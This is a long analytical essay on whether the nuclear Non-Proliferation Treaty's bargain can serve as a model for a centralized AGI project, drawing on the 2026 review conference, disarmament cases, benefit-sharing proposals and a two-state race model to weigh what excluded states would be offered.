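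This complaint still applies even if the original division between states was reasonable. A member may accept a rule that favours five states because it expects the rule to bind the rest, and India's exemption suggested that a state with a big enough market and a friendly relationship with the United States could avoid it. India had objected to a privileged class for forty years before it accepted a position close to that class.

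### The 2026 Review Conference

Members review the treaty about every five years. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reported that the latest four-week conference, held in New York until 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The main obstacle was a sentence in the draft declaring that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the United States insisted on criticising Iran, while Iran rejected the reference and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

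The dispute had begun on the opening day. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, had nominated Iran as one of 35 vice-presidents. The posts are largely ceremonial, but the United States led a long objection. Iran and some other states then argued that two nuclear-armed countries had attacked inspected facilities in a country without the bomb. One of them, Israel, has never joined the treaty. Other states, including Western ones, wanted the conference to express concern that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Both complaints can be true, and a treaty that requires inspections in only one class of states was always likely to produce this argument.

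Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided over the 2026 review conference, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and thinks such conferences shouldn't focus on regional issues. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a plan for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. But Viet said more than one section of the 2026 text had caused difficulty. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, which together cover the whole treaty.

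Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy that the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference ended without an agreed document, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). A nuclear power loses little when a conference fails, because the existing obligations stay in place, and since 1995 they have had no expiry date. The unarmed members remain under inspection, while the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states still have no timetable for disarmament.

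## Did the nuclear bargain hold, and does it fit AGI?

Countries without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their side of the NPT, while the five recognized nuclear powers have not disarmed. People who want a similar treaty for AGI usually borrow its basic exchange, in which states give up the dangerous uses of a technology in return for help with the peaceful ones. That help probably explains little of the treaty's success. AGI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that, on balance, strengthen the complaint of states excluded from the project.

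### How far the bomb spread

Kennedy's fear of 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s did not come true. The decade ended with six to eight, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device but had no arsenal, and South Africa, which had just built its first. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, counts ten states that have ever acquired the bomb. Only South Africa gave it up. Dozens of other states have the money and skill to build one, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. But Kennedy was describing a possibility, so the treaty doesn't deserve credit for the whole gap between his number and the real one.

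CSIS notes that no country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. North Korea withdrew three years before its first test in 2006. But CSIS also lists five members that secretly worked towards a bomb: Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Much of this was research-reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for peaceful purposes. The IAEA responded with stronger inspections aimed at finding hidden sites, and more than 130 countries have accepted them.

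The nuclear powers' disarmament promise, which had no deadline, has lasted less well than the promises that inspectors could check. Military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure of that year's review conference partly on the five powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks.

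### Did the treaty make the difference?

Sceptics think the treaty mostly recruited countries that didn't want the bomb anyway. Ireland, for example, campaigned for such a treaty from 1958. If most members were like Ireland, they would have built fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of thirteen earlier statistical studies found less proliferation among members, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant link.

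The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve the problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's known characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty by a given year, then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. In this matched sample, non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and members had a 1.14% chance. Membership seemed to cut the risk by about five-sixths.

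This method can match countries only on what researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide its intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but a leader's secret ambitions might be that large. There are also few nuclear programmes to study, and historians disagree about when some of them began, so changing a few dates can change the findings. By the late 1990s almost every country had joined the treaty, which left hardly any non-members for comparison. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but suspects that no statistical method can settle the question. The treaty probably helped, but nobody can confidently measure how much.

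Even if the five-sixths figure is right, it doesn't show which part of the treaty made it effective. Members received help with nuclear energy, but they also accepted inspections, gained promises from their neighbours and risked punishment if they cheated. An AGI treaty that copied only the help might copy the least important part.

### Reactors, allies and threats

The IAEA's technical co-operation programme gives its members training, equipment and advice on nuclear technology. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that countries receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium, were more likely to seek a bomb. The aid may have made a bomb easier to build, or governments that already wanted one may have been keener to ask for the aid. In either case, it did not secure restraint from the countries whose restraint was most in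 doubt.

Hymans (2011), who studied Tito's Yugoslavia, disagrees about the danger. He argues that civil nuclear co-operation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's capacity to build weapons. That would favour sharing, but it would be an odd reason to put in a treaty, since no government would accept aid on the ground that it might hold back its own scientists. Benefits could also encourage restraint because the companies that run a country's reactors need foreign fuel and parts, which gives them a reason to lobby against breaking the treaty. This would matter in South Korea, which has a large nuclear industry, but not in Ghana, which has no nuclear power stations.

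The United States had stronger means of persuasion with its allies. Bell et al. (2023) credit it with coercing or persuading West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. In the mid-1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States warned that the purchase would endanger both the alliance and American finance for South Korean power stations, and South Korea cancelled it. Nuclear aid influenced South Korea mainly because the United States could withdraw it.

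The effects of these pressures are hard to separate. In a collection of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Hal Brands wonders how much of South Korea's restraint came from the American promise of protection and how much from the American troops stationed there. Sanctions are also easy to underrate, because they would be most successful when a government saw what happened to others and never started a programme.

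*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines two common explanations of the treaty, that it was a bargain most countries wanted and that it was a cartel run by the superpowers. In its theory, most countries complied willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear states. A few wanted the bomb regardless, and the United States and the Soviet Union could force them to comply only because there were so few. The superpowers also had to act together, because one that disarmed its own allies while its rival's allies went nuclear would have put itself at a disadvantage.

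Coe and Vaynman support the theory with records of the treaty negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply. They conclude that the arrangement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. In their account, the superpowers began to co-operate after France and China acquired the bomb and became difficult allies. Leopoldo Nuti, another of the historians in Maddux's collection, thinks that Soviet fear of a German bomb and the growing balance between the superpowers mattered more. CSIS finds the theory convincing for the Cold War but points out that the treaty continued after the Cold War ended, and that France, China, Argentina and Brazil joined afterwards, so collusion can't be the whole explanation.

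Willing and reluctant countries also received different terms. In Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, the superpowers use both threats and bribes, and countries that the treaty's general terms don't satisfy need side deals. Bas and Coe, in a paper summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, argue that a government can get a deal to stop its programme only if there would otherwise be a damaging conflict, and that it gets a better deal if it seems close to success. Kenya made no threats and got the standard terms, while North Korea was promised two power stations in 1994 after threatening to leave the treaty, though they were never finished.

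If AGI followed this pattern, India would do better than Ghana, and a country that had started a large training programme would do better than one that had promised from the start not to. Benefit sharing would reward the capacity to cause trouble more than abstention, and would give governments a reason to start programmes they might not otherwise want.

The theory of collusion implies that someone would have to restrain the few countries that refused to abstain. A project led only by the United States might not be able to, because China could supply those countries with chips and models instead. Great-power co-operation is already weakening in nuclear affairs, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*. If China joined the project, the ban would be much easier to enforce, but outside states would have no other major supplier.

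### South Africa, Ukraine and Libya

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled before the country joined the NPT in 1991, and told the public about them two years later. By then the Cuban troops who had fought South African forces in Angola had left, the Cold War was over and the government was negotiating an end to apartheid. Some historians suspect that white leaders also didn't want a black government to inherit the bombs. American pressure seems to have had a more limited effect, helping to keep South Africa from revealing its weapons before it gave them up.

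Nobody has attacked South Africa since it gave up its nuclear weapons, and it regained its place in world trade, though mainly because apartheid ended. Its experience shows that a state can disarm safely once the threats it armed against have gone. It is poor evidence about whether promises to disarming states are kept, because South Africa did not disarm in return for a security guarantee. The country also kept the highly enriched uranium from its bombs and has refused to hand it over to the United States.

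When Ukraine became independent in 1991, it had about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its territory. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. Ukraine joined the NPT and had sent the last warheads to Russia by June 1996, receiving reactor fuel and American money in return. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

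The Budapest Memorandum is the strongest warning to any country asked to give something up permanently. Ukraine received the fuel within a few years, but Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders in less than twenty. The United States and Britain had offered "assurances" and avoided the word "guarantees", which might have obliged them to fight. If Russia attacked with conventional weapons, they clearly owed Ukraine only consultation.

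Keeping the warheads would not necessarily have made Ukraine safe. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed years and a lot of money to turn the warheads into a working deterrent of its own. It would also have faced pressure from Moscow and Washington while its economy was collapsing. Kazakhstan gave up its Soviet warheads for similar assurances, and nobody has invaded it.

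Libya joined the NPT in 1975, then secretly bought equipment for enriching uranium. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi renounced the programme, and the IAEA checked that he had ended it. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year and later restored full diplomatic relations. In 2011 Gaddafi threatened to crush an uprising, and NATO bombed his forces under a Security Council resolution to protect civilians. Rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already described the disarmament deal as a trick to make Libya easier to invade.

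Libya is weaker evidence than Ukraine of a broken promise. Gaddafi had cheated on the treaty, his programme was years from producing a bomb, and nobody had promised to let him put down a rebellion by any means he liked. But a government thinking about its own survival may not care about these distinctions. It might draw a similar lesson from the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's inspected nuclear sites, and from North Korea, which left the treaty, built bombs and has not been attacked.

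All three countries had bombs, warheads or crates of equipment to trade. Ghana would be promising not to build something it has never had, so it would have less to bargain with than Ukraine, but signing would not immediately weaken its defences. The danger would grow as the founders' models improved and Ghana came to depend on them.

### Reactor fuel and bombs

The NPT relies on a physical difference between reactor fuel and weapons material. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a bomb usually needs about 90%. Inspectors can weigh the uranium, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. The same plant can make both kinds of uranium, so the safeguard isn't perfect, but it lets Japan have a large nuclear industry without a bomb.

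AGI would have no equivalent of low-enriched fuel. A model that can design a vaccine may also be able to work out how to make a virus deadlier, and one that can find flaws in a hospital's software can help people repair or attack it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has a model's files can often remove this training. A supplier can most surely keep dangerous abilities from a country by withholding the whole model, or at least by running it on its own computers and monitoring how customers use it.

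Japan gave up the bomb and kept its reactors, but a country that renounced AGI would give up the civilian technology along with the military one and have to get the civilian uses from someone else. This strengthens the complaint about abstention. It also weakens any claim to an unrestricted copy of the finished model, because the founders would have a real safety reason to refuse.

The "Intelsat for AGI" plan would let countries freely train models using up to 10²⁷ FLOP. According to *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024), a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, governments can track chips much as they track uranium, which makes such a limit enforceable to some extent. But the limit separates models by size, not by whether their uses are dangerous. The enrichment level needed for a bomb has not had to be revised, whereas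 the computing limit would go out of date as developers learned to build better models with less computing. The founders would then have good reason to lower it, and a country that had accepted the original limit might have to give up more than it agreed to.

### A privilege granted in advance

The NPT's two tiers reflected the world of 1968, when no treaty could have made the five nuclear powers disarm overnight. A defender could call the arrangement an unfair starting point on the way to disarmament. AGI doesn't exist yet, so a treaty that reserved it for nine countries would create an inequality instead of recognising one, which makes the excluded states' complaint considerably stronger.

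Advocates of a monopoly can correctly reply that it is much easier to stop a technology from spreading before anyone has it, and outside states would benefit too if AGI is as dangerous as some people fear. But that is a reason to stop everyone, including the founders. They would still have to explain why they should be the exception, and unlike the nuclear powers, they couldn't point to arsenals they already had.

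The evidence of danger also differs between nuclear weapons and AGI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that nuclear controls relied on a unique global consensus created by the bomb's use in war. Everyone who negotiated the NPT knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Governments that signed an AGI treaty would be giving up a technology because of a forecast, and much of the research behind it would come from companies and countries that hoped to keep the technology for themselves. The forecast could still be right, but outside states would have a strong claim to see and test the evidence.

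A centralized AGI project would also leave fewer centres of power than the NPT did. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states included bitter rivals, and none of them could dictate to the world. An AGI project might have one leading member and no equal outside it.

Outside states could bargain before the founders had AGI, when their co-operation would be worth more to the founders because there was still a race to prevent. However, neither side would know at that point what it was trading.

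### What abstaining costs

Japan and West Germany became two of the world's largest economies without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union fell apart even though it had tens of thousands of them. Nuclear power hasn't dominated the world economy either, and Horowitz and Kahn point out that it supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. By giving up the bomb, most countries lost a weapon they would never have used, and they lost no income.

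AGI would by definition do most of the mental work that people are paid for. A country without its own could still get some of the benefits by renting one, as most countries buy airliners from abroad. But it would pay whatever the owner charged, for something that might be as important to its economy as its entire educated workforce. This is probably the largest difference between AGI and nuclear technology, and it strengthens the outside states' complaint more than any other.

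Horowitz and Kahn think AI's value, unlike the bomb's, is continuous, so a slightly worse model is only slightly less useful. A country either has the bomb or doesn't, and even a crude bomb changes how other countries treat it. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, Ghana could do most of what it wanted with models a year or two behind the best, and exclusion from the frontier would be a minor grievance.

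Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead but call it "an ambiguous and unproven concept". An AI that speeds up AI research could produce the same effect sooner, because even a short lead might keep growing. The founders of a centralized project can't rely much on Horowitz and Kahn's argument, because if being a year behind hardly matters, there is less reason for a monopoly. The founders could say that AGI's dangers are decisive while its economic advantages are not, but then the benefits they offered in return for abstention would also be worth less.

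### Copies

Each nuclear reactor costs billions of dollars to build, whereas copying a finished AI model costs almost nothing, though running it still takes chips and electricity. Once the founders had paid for AGI, they could give Ghana access without taking anything from Americans except some computing time. This strengthens the outside states' claim to use the models, because the founders couldn't refuse on the grounds that there weren't enough copies.

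Easy copying also makes theft much worse, because a gang that stole a model could make thousands of copies, while a gang that stole a warhead would have only one warhead. The founders would therefore have a further reason to keep the model on their own machines. Ghana would then have generous access, but through a connection that somebody else could switch off.

Copying might also defeat the monopoly. Horowitz and Kahn describe nuclear controls as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can get only from them. For the bomb, this is plutonium or enriched uranium. Horowitz and Kahn don't think chips are a good enough substitute, because smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies may eventually make their own, and better methods let developers use fewer chips.

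The argument about smuggling is weaker for the largest training runs, because a country could hardly hide a data centre as large as Belfield expects them to need. It is stronger for finished models, because a thief doesn't have to repeat the training.

If the AGI leaked, excluded countries willing to use a stolen model would gain an advantage over the honest ones. Kaplow (2014) found strong support, in data on violations of nuclear agreements, for the idea that a treaty's track record affects whether states comply with it later. This effect should appear where states restrain themselves because they expect others to do the same. Kenya can be fairly sure that its neighbours have no bomb, because a bomb programme needs large plants and leaves traces of uranium. It would have much more difficulty detecting a stolen AGI running in a neighbour's ordinary data centre. A promise to abstain would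 therefore give Kenya less security than the NPT does, which makes it less reasonable to demand one.

### Other models for AGI

Horowitz and Kahn want governments to stop using the nuclear comparison and look to bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that every country may have. They object to an AI cartel mainly because they think it would fail, not because it would be unfair. If they are right, outside states would be foolish to accept little in return for consenting to a monopoly that couldn't last. But aviation standards work because airlines and governments all want planes to land safely. Such standards would be less useful against a government that thought it could gain a decisive advantage by ignoring them.

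McNamara thinks the nuclear comparison offers limited lessons. A working treaty took about 25 years to achieve after the first atomic bombs, and AI is much easier to copy than nuclear weapons and has far more uses. He still thinks a treaty could stigmatize especially dangerous AI development, as the NPT has stigmatized nuclear weapons outside it. He also recommends a Cold War method in which one power takes a first step towards restraint and presses its rivals to match it.

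None of this requires a privileged class of states. McNamara mentions similar taboos against chemical and biological weapons, and the treaties banning those weapons apply equally to every member. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023. A rule against reckless AGI development could take the same form, which would meet India's old demand for one rule for everyone. Such a rule would be harder to agree on than the chemical weapons ban, because major powers expect AGI to make them rich and did not expect that of chemical weapons.

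Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, doubts that there will be any binding AGI treaty. She groups AGI with information technologies such as the internet, which governments have managed through informal co-operation at best, partly because the harm is hard to see and nobody wants to give up an advantage. But the International Telecommunication Union regulates one of her examples, the radio spectrum, through a binding treaty.

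The International Telecommunication Union gives each member one vote. In the 1970s and 1980s, developing countries complained at the Union that rich ones would fill the best satellite orbits before anyone else could launch. In 1988 the members reserved at least one orbital position for every country, including many that had no satellites and no prospect of building any. Governments thus agreed to protect latecomers' access to a technology before they could use it, although an orbital position is far less valuable than AGI and far less dangerous to give away.

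## What would outside states be offered for not building AGI?

The proposals for a centralized project would compensate states that don't build AGI with access to someone else's, help with smaller projects or a share of the profits. They don't reserve a place in AGI development for latecomers, whereas the International Telecommunication Union reserved places in orbit for them. The offers that would do most for self-determination are also the hardest to combine with a promise not to build AGI.

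### Computers, access or cash

Dennis and colleagues sort benefit sharing by what changes hands: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or money.

The resources are compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of how to train models. Governments could pool chips and share time on them, as European countries pool money for particle physics at CERN, or they could pay part of developers' cloud bills. Dennis and colleagues list sovereignty over AI development among the advantages of sharing resources, but not among those of sharing access. But each resource is of little use without the others. A data centre in Accra, for example, needs engineers, who tend to leave the country. In 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there.

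Access can mean an app, a downloadable model or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through an API cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were falling fast, but a subsidy could still put AI in many more clinics and classrooms. A subsidy would do less for self-determination, because the supplier would still choose the model's values, price and customers. A downloadable model is the exception, because a country could adapt its own copy, as Ghana could for Twi speakers.

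One subsidy programme is already under way. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that includes grants, credits for using Anthropic's models, and technical help for health, education and economic mobility in poorer countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) predicts that it will pay for real services. But it warns that a generation of health, education and farming projects would depend on one company's model, be judged by that company's own benchmarks, and face an uncertain future once the subsidy fades. It recommends independent evaluation and tests that work with any developer's model, which would also make it easier for governments to switch suppliers.

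Money is the most flexible benefit. Under a 2019 proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of world output. Governments could also tax AI companies and spend more on foreign aid, or pay into a global fund. A country such as Ghana could spend its share on hospitals, roads or AI. But money supports a country's technological self-determination only to the extent that others will sell it what it needs. If the AGI project had bought all the newest chips, even a large payment might not make Ghana any more able to develop AI.

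A promise not to train frontier models conflicts with the kind of sharing that would do most for self-determination. The founders would be unlikely to teach Indian engineers to train models that India had promised not to train. They could still help with smaller models, and the *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative tries to combine technology transfer and redistribution with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. That should be possible for software that detects crop disease, but it is much harder for a general-purpose model, because its useful and dangerous abilities are difficult to separate.

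### Leverage or coercion

Dennis and colleagues find three motives for sharing: growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the foreign policy of the states that lead in AI. They acknowledge that these can conflict. If Ghana relied on American models, Washington might value leverage that Ghana experienced as coercion.

They describe how this could happen gradually. A leading state supplies models to another country on good terms, waits until its ministries and businesses rely on them, and then threatens to withdraw them unless the country changes a policy. Or the leading state restricts trade in technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offers to ease the restriction in return for an agreement that mainly protects its own lead.

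If a state first restricts access and then offers to restore it, it is hard to say whether the offer is a benefit. In January 2025 people could use ChatGPT in all but seven of the UN's member states. Suppose Washington cut Ghana off and then offered to reconnect it in return for not building AGI. This would be an offer compared with a US-only project that shared nothing, but a threat compared with a world in which American companies sell to almost anyone who can pay. Ghana would have the stronger case for calling it a threat as long as ordinary commercial access is the norm, which it still is despite the interruption of June 2026.

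Rival donors usually limit this kind of pressure. Tech Policy Press compares AI benefit sharing to foreign aid, as a contest for influence between the United States and China, but argues that it could have larger effects because middle powers play a weaker role in supplying AI than aid. A government that quarrels with Washington over aid can ask Norway for money, but Norway has no frontier model to share.

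### Chips for Peace

An earlier proposal would give recipients more control over what they received. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), which borrows from Eisenhower's speech, suggests that the United States and its democratic allies lead a coalition with three commitments. Members would apply common safety standards to their domestic frontier AI; share its benefits, especially with members in the Global South; and stop non-members from undercutting the agreement, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of the safety rules.

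This would require less of members than a centralized project would. Each would supervise its own companies, and O'Keefe, who once worked at OpenAI, thinks the arrangement works best if private companies do most of the development. If Brazil joined, the proposal would not stop it from training a frontier model that met the standards. The coalition would try to keep non-members from developing or possessing high-risk systems, but most states willing to accept its terms could join.

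O'Keefe wants the likely recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share. They could choose subsidised access to models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity to run them, training for their own experts, or cash. He concedes that some in the Global South feel similar IAEA programmes fell short, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

O'Keefe also requires that the benefits be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection". If a country could collect chips and model files and then leave, sharing would spread the technology the coalition wanted to contain. Cash and training might meet this requirement, but a country's own copy of a powerful model would not, even though it would best protect the country in a dispute with its suppliers. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware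 and software. O'Keefe suggests procedures to check the stronger members' "unilateral impulses" but doesn't describe them.

### What good standing buys

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" makes the most detailed offer. To be in good standing, a non-member must verifiably not have tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without the organisation's permission, and must not have launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return, it may trade in AI products and buy cheap but restricted API access to the models the organisation chooses to open up. It also gets a pledge to respect its sovereignty, some equity, and a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", which the draft doesn't define.

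Ghana already has much of this. Its companies can buy access to leading models today and are free to trade in AI products. The sovereignty pledge is odder, because international law already obliges the founders to respect Ghana's sovereignty, whatever models Ghana trains. The draft's promise not to use AI to violate "any country's national sovereignty" sounds universal, but the draft lists it among the benefits that a country loses with its good standing. MacAskill probably meant to reassure outside states, but read literally, the pledge offers them protection from the founders only in return for staying in good standing. The drafters could fix this by making the pledge unconditional.

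The compute limit is also less generous than it looks, because the draft lists the right to buy frontier chips, meaning Nvidia's H100 (from 2022) or better, among the extra benefits of membership. A developer with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need nearly ten months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Nvidia's previous generation of chips is about a third as fast, so a developer using those would need more than 300,000 to finish in the same time. Brazil would therefore be allowed to train a fairly large model but would lack the best chips for doing it, unless it could buy good ones from China. It would also have more trouble running models at home, so it would depend more on the API.

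### Dividing the ten per cent

The equity is the clearest addition to what outside states have now. Suppose all 193 UN members, including the founders, qualify for the reserved 10%. Half of it is split equally, so each state gets 0.026% (5% divided by 193). The other half is split in proportion to population, so India, with about 17.8% of the world's people, gets another 0.89%. The table uses UN population estimates for 2025, with a world total of 8.23 billion, and its last column assumes that the project pays out $1 trillion a year in profits.

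| Country | Population | Equal part | Population part | Total equity | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | 0.026% | 0.889% | 0.915% | $6 |
| Nigeria | 238 million | 0.026% | 0.144% | 0.170% | $7 |
| Ghana | 35 million | 0.026% | 0.021% | 0.047% | $13 |
| Tuvalu | 9,500 | 0.026% | 0.000006% | 0.026% | $27,000 |

The founder's 52% stake would bring the United States $520 billion a year, or about $1,500 per American, although the United States would have paid for its shares and India would not. The half divided equally among countries strongly favors tiny states. Tuvalu's $259 million a year could fund its government very well, while India's $9 billion would hardly change the life of an ordinary Indian. If AGI did most of the world's mental work, profits might be far higher, but even at $10 trillion a year, each Indian's share would be only about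 $63.

Each country's share depends on how many countries qualify. If the founders took no part of the reserve, India's share would rise to just over 1%. If China also refused the compute limit, India's share would rise to about 1.2%. When one country loses its good standing, the others receive slightly more, which gives them a small reason not to protest when the founders disqualify a country.

A seat on the board of governors requires more than 1% of the investment. Reserved equity is a gift, so India's share would not count as investment and India would have no seat. If any equity counted as investment, India would qualify by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, provided the founders took none of the reserved equity. Even then, no other country would qualify through its reserved equity alone. Any votes attached to the reserved shares would matter only on major decisions, and only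 when the founders disagreed.

Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, which he defines as sharing that significantly changes the balance of power between giver and receiver. He counts model files and a veto over key decisions as power. By that definition, Forethought offers outside states almost only benefits. Justen thinks benefits might not be enough to persuade China to halt its most advanced work, because the United States could later break the agreement and leave China with little in return. Nigeria would run the same risk, but it has no such programme to halt, so it is much less likely to be offered power.

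### A leader and a laggard

How much a leading state will give depends partly on what the other state could do without a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies this with a mathematical model of two states in a technology race. The paper is preliminary, but it is useful for working out when a promise to abstain would be worth making concessions for.

The leader starts some number of discoveries ahead of the laggard. In each period, either state can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both. The leader keeps the whole benefit of a discovery that only it has, and the two states split the benefit once both have it. Any new discovery at the frontier might complete "transformative AI", a breakthrough that brings the winner a lasting gain and the loser a lasting loss. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries the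 breakthrough will take.

In the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the pact ends permanently. The pact needs no court to enforce it as long as each side expects to do worse if it ends. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first and suffers fewer accidents, while the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research.

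One of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples shows why the gap matters. Research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery yields 0.9 in every later period, and one in ten completes the breakthrough, which then brings the winner 1 per period and costs the loser 4. Each state's research also causes accidents that cost both sides an average of 0.25 per period. With these numbers the pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead:

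- At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning.
- At a gap of three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries. Each one it hands over costs it 0.45 per period forever, and the laggard is no longer threatening enough to justify that.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when the breakthrough matters a great deal and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If losing the race would reduce the leader's payoff in the example by 1 per period instead of 4, the leader has too little to fear and won't share, whatever the size of its lead. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind may drop out without being offered anything, and if they are worth too much, no pact can prevent a race. A distant laggard may still get a deal if its accidents would be harmful enough, since the leader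 then wants it to stop experimenting.

Ghana is so far behind that the leader in this model would probably pay it nothing. India has a better bargaining position, especially if it could work with others. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Robinson, Segerie and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could feasibly produce frontier models, and that these states need such a partnership to protect their sovereignty and economic competitiveness. Its drafters include K. VijayRaghavan, a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government. If this is right, such countries would give up a real opportunity by abstaining, and they could reasonably ask for much more than 0.9% of the equity. They would also do better to negotiate while the partnership was still a credible threat.

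What the leader shares matters too. In another version of the model, the leader pays the laggard money and keeps its discoveries to itself. The gap then widens, the laggard becomes less of a threat, and the leader has less and less reason to pay. The laggard can foresee the day when the payments stop and would start racing before it came. The leader can foresee that in turn, so the deal may collapse before it begins. This happens when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is a long way off. (Under some other conditions money works and shared technology doesn't.)

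Stafford and Trager mention API access as another way to compensate a laggard without teaching it how the technology works. They don't model it, but it would presumably have the same weakness as money, because a country that only rents a model doesn't get better at building one. Forethought's package consists mostly of money and access to rented models. A country that received technical knowledge would keep some ability to restart its own programme. That ability would serve self-determination and give the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal, but founders who feared theft and misuse would be most reluctant to share that knowledge.

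In the model, the pact can survive even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research. This is possible when the breakthrough is distant or accidents are likely and severe, because cheating then isn't worthwhile. Stafford and Trager read the NPT as a Goldilocks case, in which the superpowers conceded civilian nuclear help because several countries were close to being able to build a bomb.

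The model has only two states, and it assumes that technology the leader has already tested causes no further accidents in the laggard's hands. Its ending is more troubling for outside states. Once the leader reaches AGI, the laggard keeps the benefit of what it already has, but it receives nothing more under the pact and bears the loser's penalty in every later period.

### A price on self-government

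It might be wrong for a government to accept even a generous offer. If self-determination is a people's right to decide its own development, a government that takes money not to build AGI is selling part of that right. Most countries forbid citizens to sell their votes, even when buyer and seller would both be better off, partly because the poor would sell first and the rich would end up with the power. Paying countries not to build AGI could have the same effect, since Norway could afford to refuse the money and Malawi probably couldn't. The ministers who signed would also spend the money now, while the restriction would fall on people too young to have voted for them.

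The usual reply is that states trade away freedom of action in every treaty. Members of the World Trade Organization have given up setting tariffs as they please, and Germany gave up the mark. The International Court of Justice regarded the power to accept such limits as part of sovereignty. On this view, it would be patronising to tell Ghana that its freedom to build AGI was too valuable to sell. Ghana can't use that freedom now and may not be able to for decades, but it could spend the money on hospitals next year.

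The reply is right that a state need not be ashamed of accepting payment for a promise, but most treaties of this kind bind the other parties too. Every country that adopted the euro gave up its own currency, and Germany got a seat on the council that sets the euro's interest rates. Under the Intelsat plan, outside states would have to ask for permission for large training runs from an organisation that the founders would control.

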